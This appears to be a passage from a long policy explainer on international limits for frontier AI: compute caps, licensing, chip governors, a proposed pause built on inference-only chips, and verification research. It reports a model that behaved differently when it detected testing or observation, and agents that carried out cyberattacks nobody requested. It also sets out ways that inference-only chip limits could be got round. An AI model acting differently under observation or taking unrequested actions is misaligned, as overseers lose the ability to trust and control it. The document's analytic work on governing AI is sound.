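The company first declares the run to its national authority. Under the accounting rules in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, the total compute includes preparing the data, fine-tuning the model and training any other model whose output went into the data. If an older model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train wrote some of the training text, the company must declare 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. This rule prevents a developer from using a model above the cap to teach one below it. But the total excludes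 trial runs that the company's staff judge and discard, so much of a developer's experimental work would not be counted.

The data centre needs its own licence. ControlAI would require it to track its hardware and check its customers' identities. Scholefield and colleagues would also have cloud providers report how much compute each customer used. The authority could compare these reports with the company's declaration.

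To get approval, the company would have to give ControlAI's regulator a detailed plan for reducing risks, including procedures for shutting the system down. Aguirre's requirements depend on the model's expected capabilities. Registration is enough if the model is expected to be strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but if it is expected to be strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. Capabilities are hard to predict, and the company has a reason to give a low estimate. Requiring permission at each stage of development would help. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from a research programme at Cambridge, treats broad training, specialisation and release as separate stages, so a regulator could correct an early misjudgement at the next stage.

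Aguirre proposes that, during training, the chips report to a remote "governor" that authorises a limited amount of computation at a time. If each authorisation covered 10^25 FLOP, the company would need a new one about every 29 days. The authority could stop the run by withholding the next authorisation, provided the controls in the chips worked. The chips would eventually report to an international agency too, so that other governments would not have to rely on the company's home government.

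Suppose the national safety institute tests the model after 100 days and again after 200. Its staff can examine the weights and retrain the model to find out what it could do without its safeguards. If the second test reveals an unacceptable risk, a conditional treaty requires the government to pause the run. But by then the company has completed about 7 × 10^25 FLOP of training and has a dangerous model stored on its computers. The authorities would have to secure every saved copy as well as switch off the chips.

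If the model passes, the company needs approval from every country where it will be available. Aguirre would require a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. A model strong in all three properties would also need a kill switch that nobody could remove, along with guarantees that it was aligned with human values and resistant to misuse. Developers do not yet know how to give such guarantees. The kill switch would probably rule out publishing the weights, since anyone with them could alter the model.

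The number of applications might be manageable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But each model would need months of testing by people whom governments trusted with its weights, and it would be hard to recruit enough of them.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. A model's capabilities also depend on the quality of its data, its design and how its developer refines it, and its danger depends partly on how people use it. Cohere develops AI models and has an interest in lighter rules, but supporters of caps largely agree with it on this. Aguirre calls compute a "very imperfect" proxy and suggests that an expert virology model might need close scrutiny even if it could do nothing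 else. JOLT Digest (2026), an American law publication, says that more efficient designs could make FLOP-based definitions unsustainable.

Defenders of compute limits usually argue that compute is only a first filter and that the alternatives are harder to measure. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers have no standard way to measure data quality and find model designs hard to quantify. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggests focusing on developers instead, for instance by regulating any company whose yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a certain level. That would cover a large developer that can build powerful models with small training runs, but it would be less useful against a state that spread its programme across many organisations.

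This is a convincing defence of the licence threshold. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money, but the regulator can examine the model. The cap, by contrast, depends on compute alone, so a harmless run above it is as illegal as a dangerous one. Aguirre accepts this because he wants the limits between rival states to be as unambiguous as possible.

### Would a cap near the frontier restrain anyone?

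A cap that no developer has reached stops nothing at first, but it prevents larger training runs later. If the recent fivefold annual growth continued without a cap, the largest runs would be 25 times larger after two years and about 3,000 times larger after five.

The proposed caps are also less permissive than they were in 2025. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about five times what Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would allow. Aguirre's cap covers all the computation behind a model's output, so companies would have to withdraw any model above it as well as cancel its successor. Governments might prefer to raise the cap to match current practice, but if they do that each time negotiations fall behind, the cap will never restrain anyone.

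A more serious problem is that a model below the cap might already be dangerous. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit, unless quite low, probably would not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt civilisation. He relies on liability and licensing for such systems and keeps the cap as a backstop against superintelligence. Each year, better algorithms will also let developers train more capable models with 10^27 FLOP, so regulators would have to rely more on licences over time. If the danger begins below 10^27 FLOP, the two-level treaties depend on tests that can detect a dangerous model before anyone finishes training it.

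## The case for ending production of chips that can train

Under the MIRI draft and the licensing treaties, factories could keep making chips capable of training frontier models, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them for that. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at American, British and Canadian institutions published a working paper in which they propose ending production of such chips. They call their plan a "hardwired pause".

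Three of them, all Berkeley professors, have presented it to a wider public. The economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that a global pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more. Fithian and Holliday explain the mechanism further in a Nautilus interview, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

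### How the pause would work

The United States and China, and preferably other states, would agree to stop training new frontier models for about ten years. Chipmakers would stop making training-capable chips and switch to inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but are of little practical use for training new ones. Until enough of these were available, existing chips would keep AI services running, and inspectors would register those chips and check that nobody used them for training. Owners would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. Some training-capable chips could remain in what the Mint article calls "scientific preserves", internationally governed centres where researchers would run declared, transparent workloads.

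Holliday says the group studied only the case in which both governments want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too. An American pause without China might encourage Beijing to take an interest, but it would not last the full ten years. Fithian thinks that if one superpower refused, the others could slow it considerably by withholding parts of the supply chain, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder.

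The main advantage of ending production, compared with a treaty that only monitors chips, is that the compute available for breaking the agreement would stop growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between the two countries as a game, points out that if compute keeps growing while both sides comply, a secret programme can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Under the hardwired pause, a violator's supply of training-capable chips would shrink each year.

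A smaller stock of chips would also make the return to training after a pause more gradual. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the worry that chips would improve and accumulate during a pause, so that developers could train far larger models as soon as it ended. The article finds no comparable case in other technologies, which is some reason to discount the worry, but a pause that left few training chips would largely avoid such a jump.

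As a harsher fallback, Scher and colleagues consider banning all new AI chips if states cannot track production or prevent smuggling. They also warn that factories matter more than chips in the long run, since an AI chip typically lasts only a few years while a factory can keep producing more. The hardwired pause would leave the factories standing. A state that withdrew would need a training-capable design and time to manufacture it in quantity, so the plan would delay a return to racing but could not rule it out.

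### What training needs that inference does not

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to get the numbers that go into the next step:

y = Wx

Inference repeats this through many layers until the model produces an output. Training starts with the same forward pass, measures the error in the output and then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it. Let g be the rate at which the error changes as y changes. Each layer then needs two more multiplications:

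correction to the weights: g × xᵀ

signal for the layer before: Wᵀ × g

The small T means that rows and columns are swapped. These two steps make up the backward pass. A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the backward pass takes about 4, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone.

Training also needs much more memory. During inference, a chip can discard most intermediate values as soon as the next layer has used them. During training, it must keep each layer's input x until the backward pass reaches that layer, or recompute it. Common training methods also store a correction and several running averages for each weight. Training typically uses about 16 bytes per weight, while inference needs 2 or fewer. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes during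 inference. During training it takes up 1.6 terabytes, before counting the intermediate values. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least three chips for inference and twenty for training.

In a large training run, many copies of the model process different data at once and must combine their corrections after each step. For the same model, each copy has about 200 gigabytes of corrections to combine at every step, which requires fast links across the whole data centre. Copies that serve customers can work independently, so only the chips that share a copy need fast links.

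A designer could therefore build a chip that performs operations only in forward order, has little memory beyond what the model and its conversations need, and has fast connections to only a few other chips. The chip could also be unable to change the weights while it runs. A determined user could work around some of these limits. Since the backward pass is also multiplication, someone who can load any weights could load the weight table with its rows and columns swapped and get Wᵀg from a forward-only chip. Other training methods need no backward pass. They change the weights slightly at random, run the model again and keep the changes that help, but they are usually very slow for large models. The aim is thus to make training too inefficient to be worthwhile, and whether this succeeds depends on how much inefficiency a state would tolerate.

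The makers of existing inference chips had no reason to prevent training, so these chips are a limited guide to how well future ones could prevent it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as examples of hardware built for inference. It cites a 2023 blog post about training on Inferentia and judges that users could probably repurpose some of these chips with little effort. Others may already be too inflexible to train on. The paper rates inference-only manufacturing as moderately feasible, within one to four years, but expects people to try hard to overcome the restrictions.

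### Chips limited to approved models

An inference-only chip can still run any model that suits its design, including one trained in secret. Holliday suggests that the chips could also be designed to run only models that have passed safety standards. They might check for a regulator's digital signature before loading the weights, in which case the restriction would work only if a state that owns the chip could not bypass the check.

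Manufacturers could avoid the lock by building one approved model into the circuit. An ordinary processor fetches the weights from memory as it works. In a model-specific chip, the weights are part of the physical pattern of the silicon, so the chip needs only a small writable memory for the user's conversation. A frontier model would probably be spread across many chips.

| Chip | Models it can run | Obstacle to training | How the owner changes the model |
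|---|---|---|---|
| General AI chip | Any | None | Loads new weights |
| Inference-only | Any that suits its design | Training is slow and expensive | Loads new weights |
| Inference-only with a lock | Approved models | As above, and the lock rejects altered weights | Loads newly approved weights |
| Model-specific | One | The chip cannot store altered weights | Replaces the chip |

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday report that model-specific chips already exist but have limited commercial appeal because developers replace their frontier models often. A pause would remove that drawback. These chips also save the time and energy that ordinary chips use to fetch weights, so owners might choose them voluntarily.

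### What would continue, and at what cost

Under the hardwired pause, people could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building products on them and adding capacity to serve customers. The authors expect states to get the economic benefits of inference without the disruption that more powerful models might bring. Nautilus reports that Fithian and Holliday do not think the plan would crash the American economy. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by two MIRI researchers, argues that states could prevent new AI computing capacity with minimal impact on consumer hardware.

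The Mint article does not estimate the cost or length of the transition, and both could be considerable. If the estimate of one to four years for inference-only manufacturing is right, governments would have to choose in the meantime between letting factories keep making training-capable chips, all of which would later have to be retired, and stopping production and accepting a gap in supply.

Ending training would free some existing hardware to fill that gap. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, and if it still does, moving that half to inference would roughly double what it can offer customers. But by Epoch AI's index, the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate it doubles in about five and a half months, so the freed hardware would cover only the beginning of a gap that could last years. AI services would continue, but they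 would probably become more expensive or harder to get.

The authors also warn that the existing frontier developers could become privileged monopolists. Nobody could train a rival to an approved model, and chips with that model built into their circuits would tie customers to its developer. Governments would have to regulate prices and access, perhaps as they do for electricity networks.

### The chips already in use

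A production ban would not directly affect the roughly 20.2 million AI chips already in use. Fithian responds that an evader would need a great many of them. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. According to the Mint article, going significantly further would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the evader would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers.

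One hundred thousand chips are about 0.5% of the existing stock, so a census that found 99% would still miss about 200,000. That would be enough for a run like Astra's if the chips were all modern and had the same owner. In practice, many would be older and weaker, and they would be spread among different owners. A census could therefore miss small companies' chips without much harm, but it would have to find any large government programme.

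Fithian expects records to reveal most of the hardware, because AI chips are expensive and companies keep documents when they make, sell and depreciate them. American businesses declare such purchases to save tax. These records are good evidence against a company hiding its chips, but much weaker against a state, which can keep its own programme out of its tax files. Fithian adds that China has less hardware than OpenAI, so a secret Chinese programme would have to take a large share of the country's AI chips, and other users would notice the shortage. Mint still concedes that a pause might fail without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

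The registered chips would also need supervision for as long as they remained in service. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require companies to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers. This simple rule would require no new hardware, and the project sees it as a stopgap. Under the hardwired pause, it could apply until the old chips were gone.

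Training-capable chips would be hard to retire because, as they became scarce, each one would be worth more to anyone who wanted to cheat. Owners normally replace old chips when newer ones do the same work more cheaply, and they might replace these with inference-only chips for the same reason. But the old chips could then be sold second-hand and end up in a hidden cluster, so owners would have to destroy them under supervision or send them to a scientific preserve.

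Safety researchers would probably need to train models in the preserves, and larger centres could make their work more useful. But a centre with 100,000 modern chips could also train a frontier model, and the host country could seize the centre if the agreement collapsed. The Mint article sets no limit on the preserves' size. Spreading them across several countries and keeping each well below the scale needed for a frontier run would reduce the danger but also restrict the research.

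### Post-training that is mostly inference

Post-training that rewards correct answers begins with the model attempting many problems. These attempts are ordinary inference, so inference-only chips could produce them in any quantity.

Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at each problem and the developer trains only on the best one. If all attempts are equally long, generating them uses 30 × 2 = 60 FLOP per weight for every 6 FLOP of training, so only a little over 9% of the computation needs training-capable chips. In a programme of 10^24 FLOP, that is about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in about 160 days. A much smaller cluster is therefore worrying for post-training than for training a new frontier model, and Fithian's estimate of 100,000 chips does not apply to post-training.

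Memory would limit such a small cluster. At 16 bytes per weight, sixteen H100s can train a model of at most 80 billion weights, and frontier models are probably much larger. But developers can leave the original weights unchanged and train only small additional tables, called adapters, which need far less memory. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes a system that does this on a phone. The phone's inference chip handles the unchanged layers, while its ordinary processor stores and updates the adapters. The same arrangement could in principle work between a large inference cluster and a small number of ordinary processors.

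A developer whose chip accepts any weights can repeatedly improve a model, load the new version and generate better attempts for further training. A lock that accepts only approved models would break this cycle. Fixed weights would too, if the chip returned only finished text and did not support adapters. Manufacturers may want to support adapters, however, because customers use them to tailor models to their own work. Even a sealed chip could generate text for training another model elsewhere.

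Holliday replies that inference-only chips would prevent training whether a person or an AI system attempted it, so AI could not improve itself by training successors on them. This holds only if training cannot move to other hardware, and it leaves out gains that require no training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described developers turning to "reasoning", in which a finished model does more computation before it answers. A decade of cheap inference chips would let companies run existing models for longer and in larger groups. AI systems could also use these chips to search for better training methods, which someone could then apply on the remaining chips that can train, or when the pause ended.

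How much this matters depends on when the pause begins. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that if developers had already built catastrophically dangerous systems, states should look for prohibited uses or confirm that chips ran only approved models. A hardwired pause that began after such systems existed would need locked or model-specific chips from the start.

### Ten years with old models

For many businesses, the loss might be small at first. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observes that mainstream companies are adopting AI slowly and that few can make full use of the newest models. The author's bank, for example, still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* goes further, claiming that today's models alone could transform science, medicine and the economy.

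Research would probably suffer more. The Mint column also mentions 722 manuscripts from OpenAI that claim to settle 377 open mathematical questions. If even some of these claims are correct, better models can do valuable work that older ones cannot, and a ten-year pause would delay that work. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). But Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. Eichengreen and his colleagues answer only the claim that a pause is infeasible and leave policymakers to decide whether it is desirable.

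Old models would also keep their faults. Giving a model recent documents helps with outdated knowledge, but correcting its behaviour usually requires changing its weights. A scientific preserve could train a corrected version, and owners of locked chips could load it once regulators approved it. Owners of model-specific chips would have to buy new chips or keep running the model with the known flaw.

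Regulators would therefore need to be unusually confident in a model before allowing anyone to build it into hardware. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers who tested Astra found that about half the time it could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The researchers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe.

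## The case for building verification before agreeing on limits

The MIRI draft, the licensing treaties and the hardwired pause all start with a limit and then address how inspectors could check it. Another group would have governments build the means of checking an agreement now and decide later whether to limit anything. Some people in this group expect to need a slowdown soon and others doubt that one would be worthwhile, but both can support the same research.

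### Why the tools would come first

On this view, no state will accept a limit unless it can tell whether its rivals are complying. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies in the same position.

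A simple model shows what verification changes. Let a state's payoff be T if it races while its rival holds back, R if both hold back and P if both race, with T greater than R and R greater than P. Suppose the rival detects cheating with probability d, and both then return to racing. Holding back is the better choice when:

R > (1 − d) × T + d × P, which means d > (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

If T is 10, R is 6 and P is 2, the rival needs a detection rate above 50%. If a secret lead were worth 50 instead of 10, the rival would need a rate above about 92%. These numbers are illustrative, but a state that expects superintelligence to be decisive will value a secret lead very highly, so deterring it would take better detection tools. The result also depends on the rival finding out early enough to catch up.

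The other half of the argument is that the tools will take years to build and hardly anyone is building them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. The MIRI group counts 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, about 100 times as many.

### From Anthropic's statement to a programme of research

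Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took up this position on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They argue that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic would help develop the systems needed to verify a pause, and expects to join one if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably do the same. Favaro and Clark think this will be harder than past arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever continues in secret could inherit the lead. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Earlier verification regimes, such as the one for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark write that "we don't have that long."

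Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing the week before, and that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had earlier accused it of trying to shape regulation to suit itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing. A commercial motive would not make the argument wrong. A bigger difficulty is that three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, so officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect that a pause was meant to preserve that lead.

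On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They do not yet call for a slowdown or specify what level of automation would warrant one, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

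Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities, though without halting training. He gives two reasons. AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

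1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where coordination is legally difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

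Amodei considers evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to working with evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that this work had begun by November, and calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei therefore would not make American limits wait for international verification.

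thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Even full access would settle only whether companies keep their promises at home. China would want evaluators whom it trusted, and Anthropic is unlikely to give Chinese officials an employee's access to its models. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake.

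The Institute for Progress is the least committed to slowing down. In its August 2026 report on American policy, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they "aren't certain" whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, especially since governments might regulate badly. They therefore look for "low-regret" measures, which cost little or are useful even if the feared risks never appear. If slowing down became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and give companies that crossed one incentives to move staff and chips to safety research or to serving customers.

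Verification research suits this approach because it would give governments more precise options. The Institute argues that a reliable international agreement today would probably depend on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres, so "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement that inspectors could already monitor declared facilities relies on the same crude fallback. Better tools therefore matter more for a licensing treaty, where inspectors must distinguish permitted from prohibited training, than for a halt, where they could simply confirm that the chips are off.

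### What the Oxford study thinks states could verify

Harack and colleagues examined several kinds of agreement and judged whether states could verify them today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
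| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The treaties described so far would mostly regulate computation in data centres. Satellites and spies can show a rival where large facilities are, but they cannot reliably show what the chips inside are computing. The host state therefore has to cooperate and prove, without revealing its secrets, that no prohibited training took place.

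In one scheme from the study, operators would install purpose-built verification hardware in their data centres to gather evidence of what the chips are doing. The parties would also create a separate data centre that all of them had inspected closely enough to trust. Its computers could analyse sensitive evidence and release only the result. By the study's estimate, states could verify rules for data centres this way "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. The hardware does not exist yet, so it would first have to be built and tested. Meanwhile, states could share knowledge of risks or pool resources, both of which they can already verify.

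Harack and colleagues deliberately made a cautious estimate. They assumed that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. They consider their proposals workable even if all four assumptions hold. Harack's co-authors include Aaron Scher of MIRI, so some advocates of a halt are also interested in this research.

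Confidence is still moderate because the study's finding that verification "appears" possible is a judgement about designs. Nobody has yet run a complete system against a state trying to cheat. The timetable also depends on work that has hardly begun. If governments started in earnest now, a five-year effort would finish in late 2031. The Institute for Progress cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. If they are right and the work takes the full five years, the tools would be ready about three years too late.

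### Prototypes, mock treaties and budgets

The Institute for Progress has the most detailed plan for building verification. It would start by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's centre for testing advanced AI, at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. That money would cover all of CAISI's work. With industry, CAISI would also lead an AI Verification Consortium that would decide what an agreement might need to verify, set deadlines and fund engineering teams.

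The cost of hardware is a major obstacle for these teams. A modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would ask AI companies and cloud providers to donate equipment for shared testbeds, where engineers could tamper with verification devices and try to break them.

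Organisers would give small prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as working out from power readings what kind of job a data centre is running. In a larger competition, national AI institutes, companies and other teams would rehearse a treaty. Each team would receive a cluster of less than 1 megawatt, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s, and run real training or inference on it. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use the clusters, and organisers would pay them for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

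A cluster of that size could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the normal cap in the MIRI draft, in about a month. The competition could therefore realistically test a treaty with a low threshold. It would be a weaker test of whether inspectors could spot one forbidden job among the many running on 100,000 chips.

The next step would be a pilot data centre with all the verification equipment installed, which intelligence agencies would help to attack. The pilot should show whether the parts work together and what they cost to operate. Separately, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) would fund complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science. The precedent is Project Vela, in which DARPA, then called ARPA, developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests.

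None of this equipment would reveal an undeclared data centre, so the Institute wants intelligence agencies to get better at finding large stocks of foreign chips.

### Could preparation become an excuse for delay?

A company that promises to pause once verification works can keep building until then, and because no tool is perfect, it will always have a reason to delay the pause. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, made a similar complaint when they called the United States Senate's nine "insight forums" on AI a "stalling tactic" that diverted pressure for regulation into closed meetings dominated by industry.

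Limits could also come before verification. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) makes a slowdown the immediate goal, to allow time for building verification. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad. It expects domestic limits to slow China as well. Both approaches avoid waiting for perfect verification tools, but the country that moves first has to accept some risk that others will catch up in the meantime.

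Supporters of building verification first can answer that every proposed treaty needs verification tools, so starting now shortens the wait whatever governments later decide. States also would not have to wait for the best technology in an emergency. The Institute for Progress expects that governments may want a deal before the tools are ready, and that intelligence agencies would then do much of the checking. It also recommends that CAISI write guidelines in advance, including "if-then" commitments that set out which levels of capability or risk would trigger a response.

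These answers justify the research but do not guarantee that anyone will act on it. The employees' letter has no deadline, Anthropic's promise depends on what its competitors do, and the Institute does not recommend that the government or companies commit to following its guidelines. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on an acceptable detection rate. Otherwise, a party that preferred to keep building could raise the standard each time engineers met it.

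### Surveillance without a treaty

Governments could also use many of these tools without ever agreeing on limits. The Institute for Progress proposes that American agencies gather intelligence on Chinese AI executives, lead researchers and computer systems, partly to find out where China is evading export controls. This intelligence would be useful in a race as well as under a treaty. Meters built to reassure another country could show a government which domestic companies were training large models, and officials could use this information to favour some over others.

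The Institute recognises part of this danger. One of its criteria is that a policy should not create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. The proposed devices would also reveal as little as possible. A meter might record only power use and similar data, and an AI inspector could report whether the operator had broken the agreement and then erase its memory. Harack and colleagues believe such systems can protect the privacy and security of everyone involved.

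This answers the fear of exposing trade secrets or military work well, but it does not settle who may order an inspection. A state can refuse to join a treaty or withdraw from it, but a company has much less power to refuse its own government, so domestic law would have to limit what information officials could collect from the devices.

The Institute's proposal would give China a further reason for distrust, because CAISI would advise on export controls as well as lead the verification consortium. Chinese officials might conclude that the hardware was designed to enforce those controls. The Institute does recommend that Washington use its existing talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures jointly. Chinese engineers who helped design and attack the prototypes could see what the devices record, instead of having to take apart the finished product or rely on American assurances.

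## The case against binding limits

The Institute for Progress is undecided about slowing AI development, but others firmly oppose binding limits. Better verification would address only some of their objections. They argue that delay means more deaths and less economic growth, that a limit gives an advantage to whoever breaks it, and that an international monitor would hold too much power. They also think the danger from AI is too uncertain to justify these drawbacks.

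### The cost of delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests heavily in AI, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. He calls such deaths a form of murder.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of it, gives a more careful version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper. He counts only people alive today, nearly all of whom will die within a century anyway. Superintelligence might end ageing. If people then kept the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds, they would live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 now. Let p be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Building it raises life expectancy when:

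(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which means p < 97%

This compares building superintelligence with never building it, but most treaties propose a delay. A simpler sum, in the same spirit, counts how many of today's people would survive. Suppose a share m of them die during the delay, while safety research lowers the risk from p to q. Waiting saves more of them when:

(1 − q) × (1 − m) > 1 − p

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so about 7% of people alive today would die during a ten-year pause. By this argument, someone who puts the risk of AI disaster at 10% should support the pause only if it would cut the risk below about 3%. For someone who starts at 50%, a cut to 46% would be enough. The argument is therefore weak against MIRI, which expects disaster, but strong against the claim that a 10% risk justifies a halt lasting decades.

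The calculation assumes that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. If it prevented only a tenth of them, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk only from 10% to 9.3%. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, and much of the dispute is about whether to count them. Bostrom included them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

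Bostrom argues that, under many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The MIRI draft would halt development much earlier.

The economic version of the argument has support in the White House. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Donald Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The amount lost would depend on the treaty's terms. If existing models stayed in use, the loss would be the additional value that more capable models could have provided, which nobody can yet estimate well.

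### The reward for cheating

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He reasons that governments will take the dangers seriously only once they understand how powerful AI will be. By then they will also see that a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates. He expects each side to want to break out of the agreement and to fear that the other is about to.

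Aschenbrenner compares limits on AI with nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a rival that secretly built a hundred more would have gained little. If both had disarmed completely, a hundred secret warheads would have been decisive. He thinks a limit on AI would resemble complete disarmament, especially while the technology is changing fast. He proposes that the United States build a clear lead and use part of it to work on safety.

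American officials reason similarly. Trump has resisted calls to slow down because he believes doing so would help China catch up, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the diplomacy, said in May that he did not think there would be AI talks if China were ahead, as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports.

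Aschenbrenner's comparison is a serious problem for any treaty whose parties cannot restart quickly. It is a smaller problem for an agreement that leaves both sides with similar hardware and a way to respond, as Plan A tries to do. The comparison also assumes that the winner of the race would control what it built. A government that expected superintelligence to escape its control would gain nothing by reaching it first, even if inspections were poor. Deterring cheating therefore depends partly on whether leaders believe the warnings about alignment, and few seem to at present.

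### Power in the hands of the monitor

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in 2023 in response to proposals for licensing frontier models. A general-purpose model can be used for almost anything, so its developer cannot guarantee that everyone will use it safely. Howard concludes that regulators who try to make models safe, rather than regulating how people use them, will end up restricting who may have them. Large companies and governments would keep full access and become much more powerful than everyone else. The people most eager for power would then try to take control of those institutions.

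Howard was writing about domestic law, but a treaty would extend the same powers across borders. Under the MIRI draft, officials from two countries could veto medium-sized training runs anywhere, and a technical body could decide which AI research people may publish. If chips needed regular permission to run, whoever granted it could switch off another country's AI.

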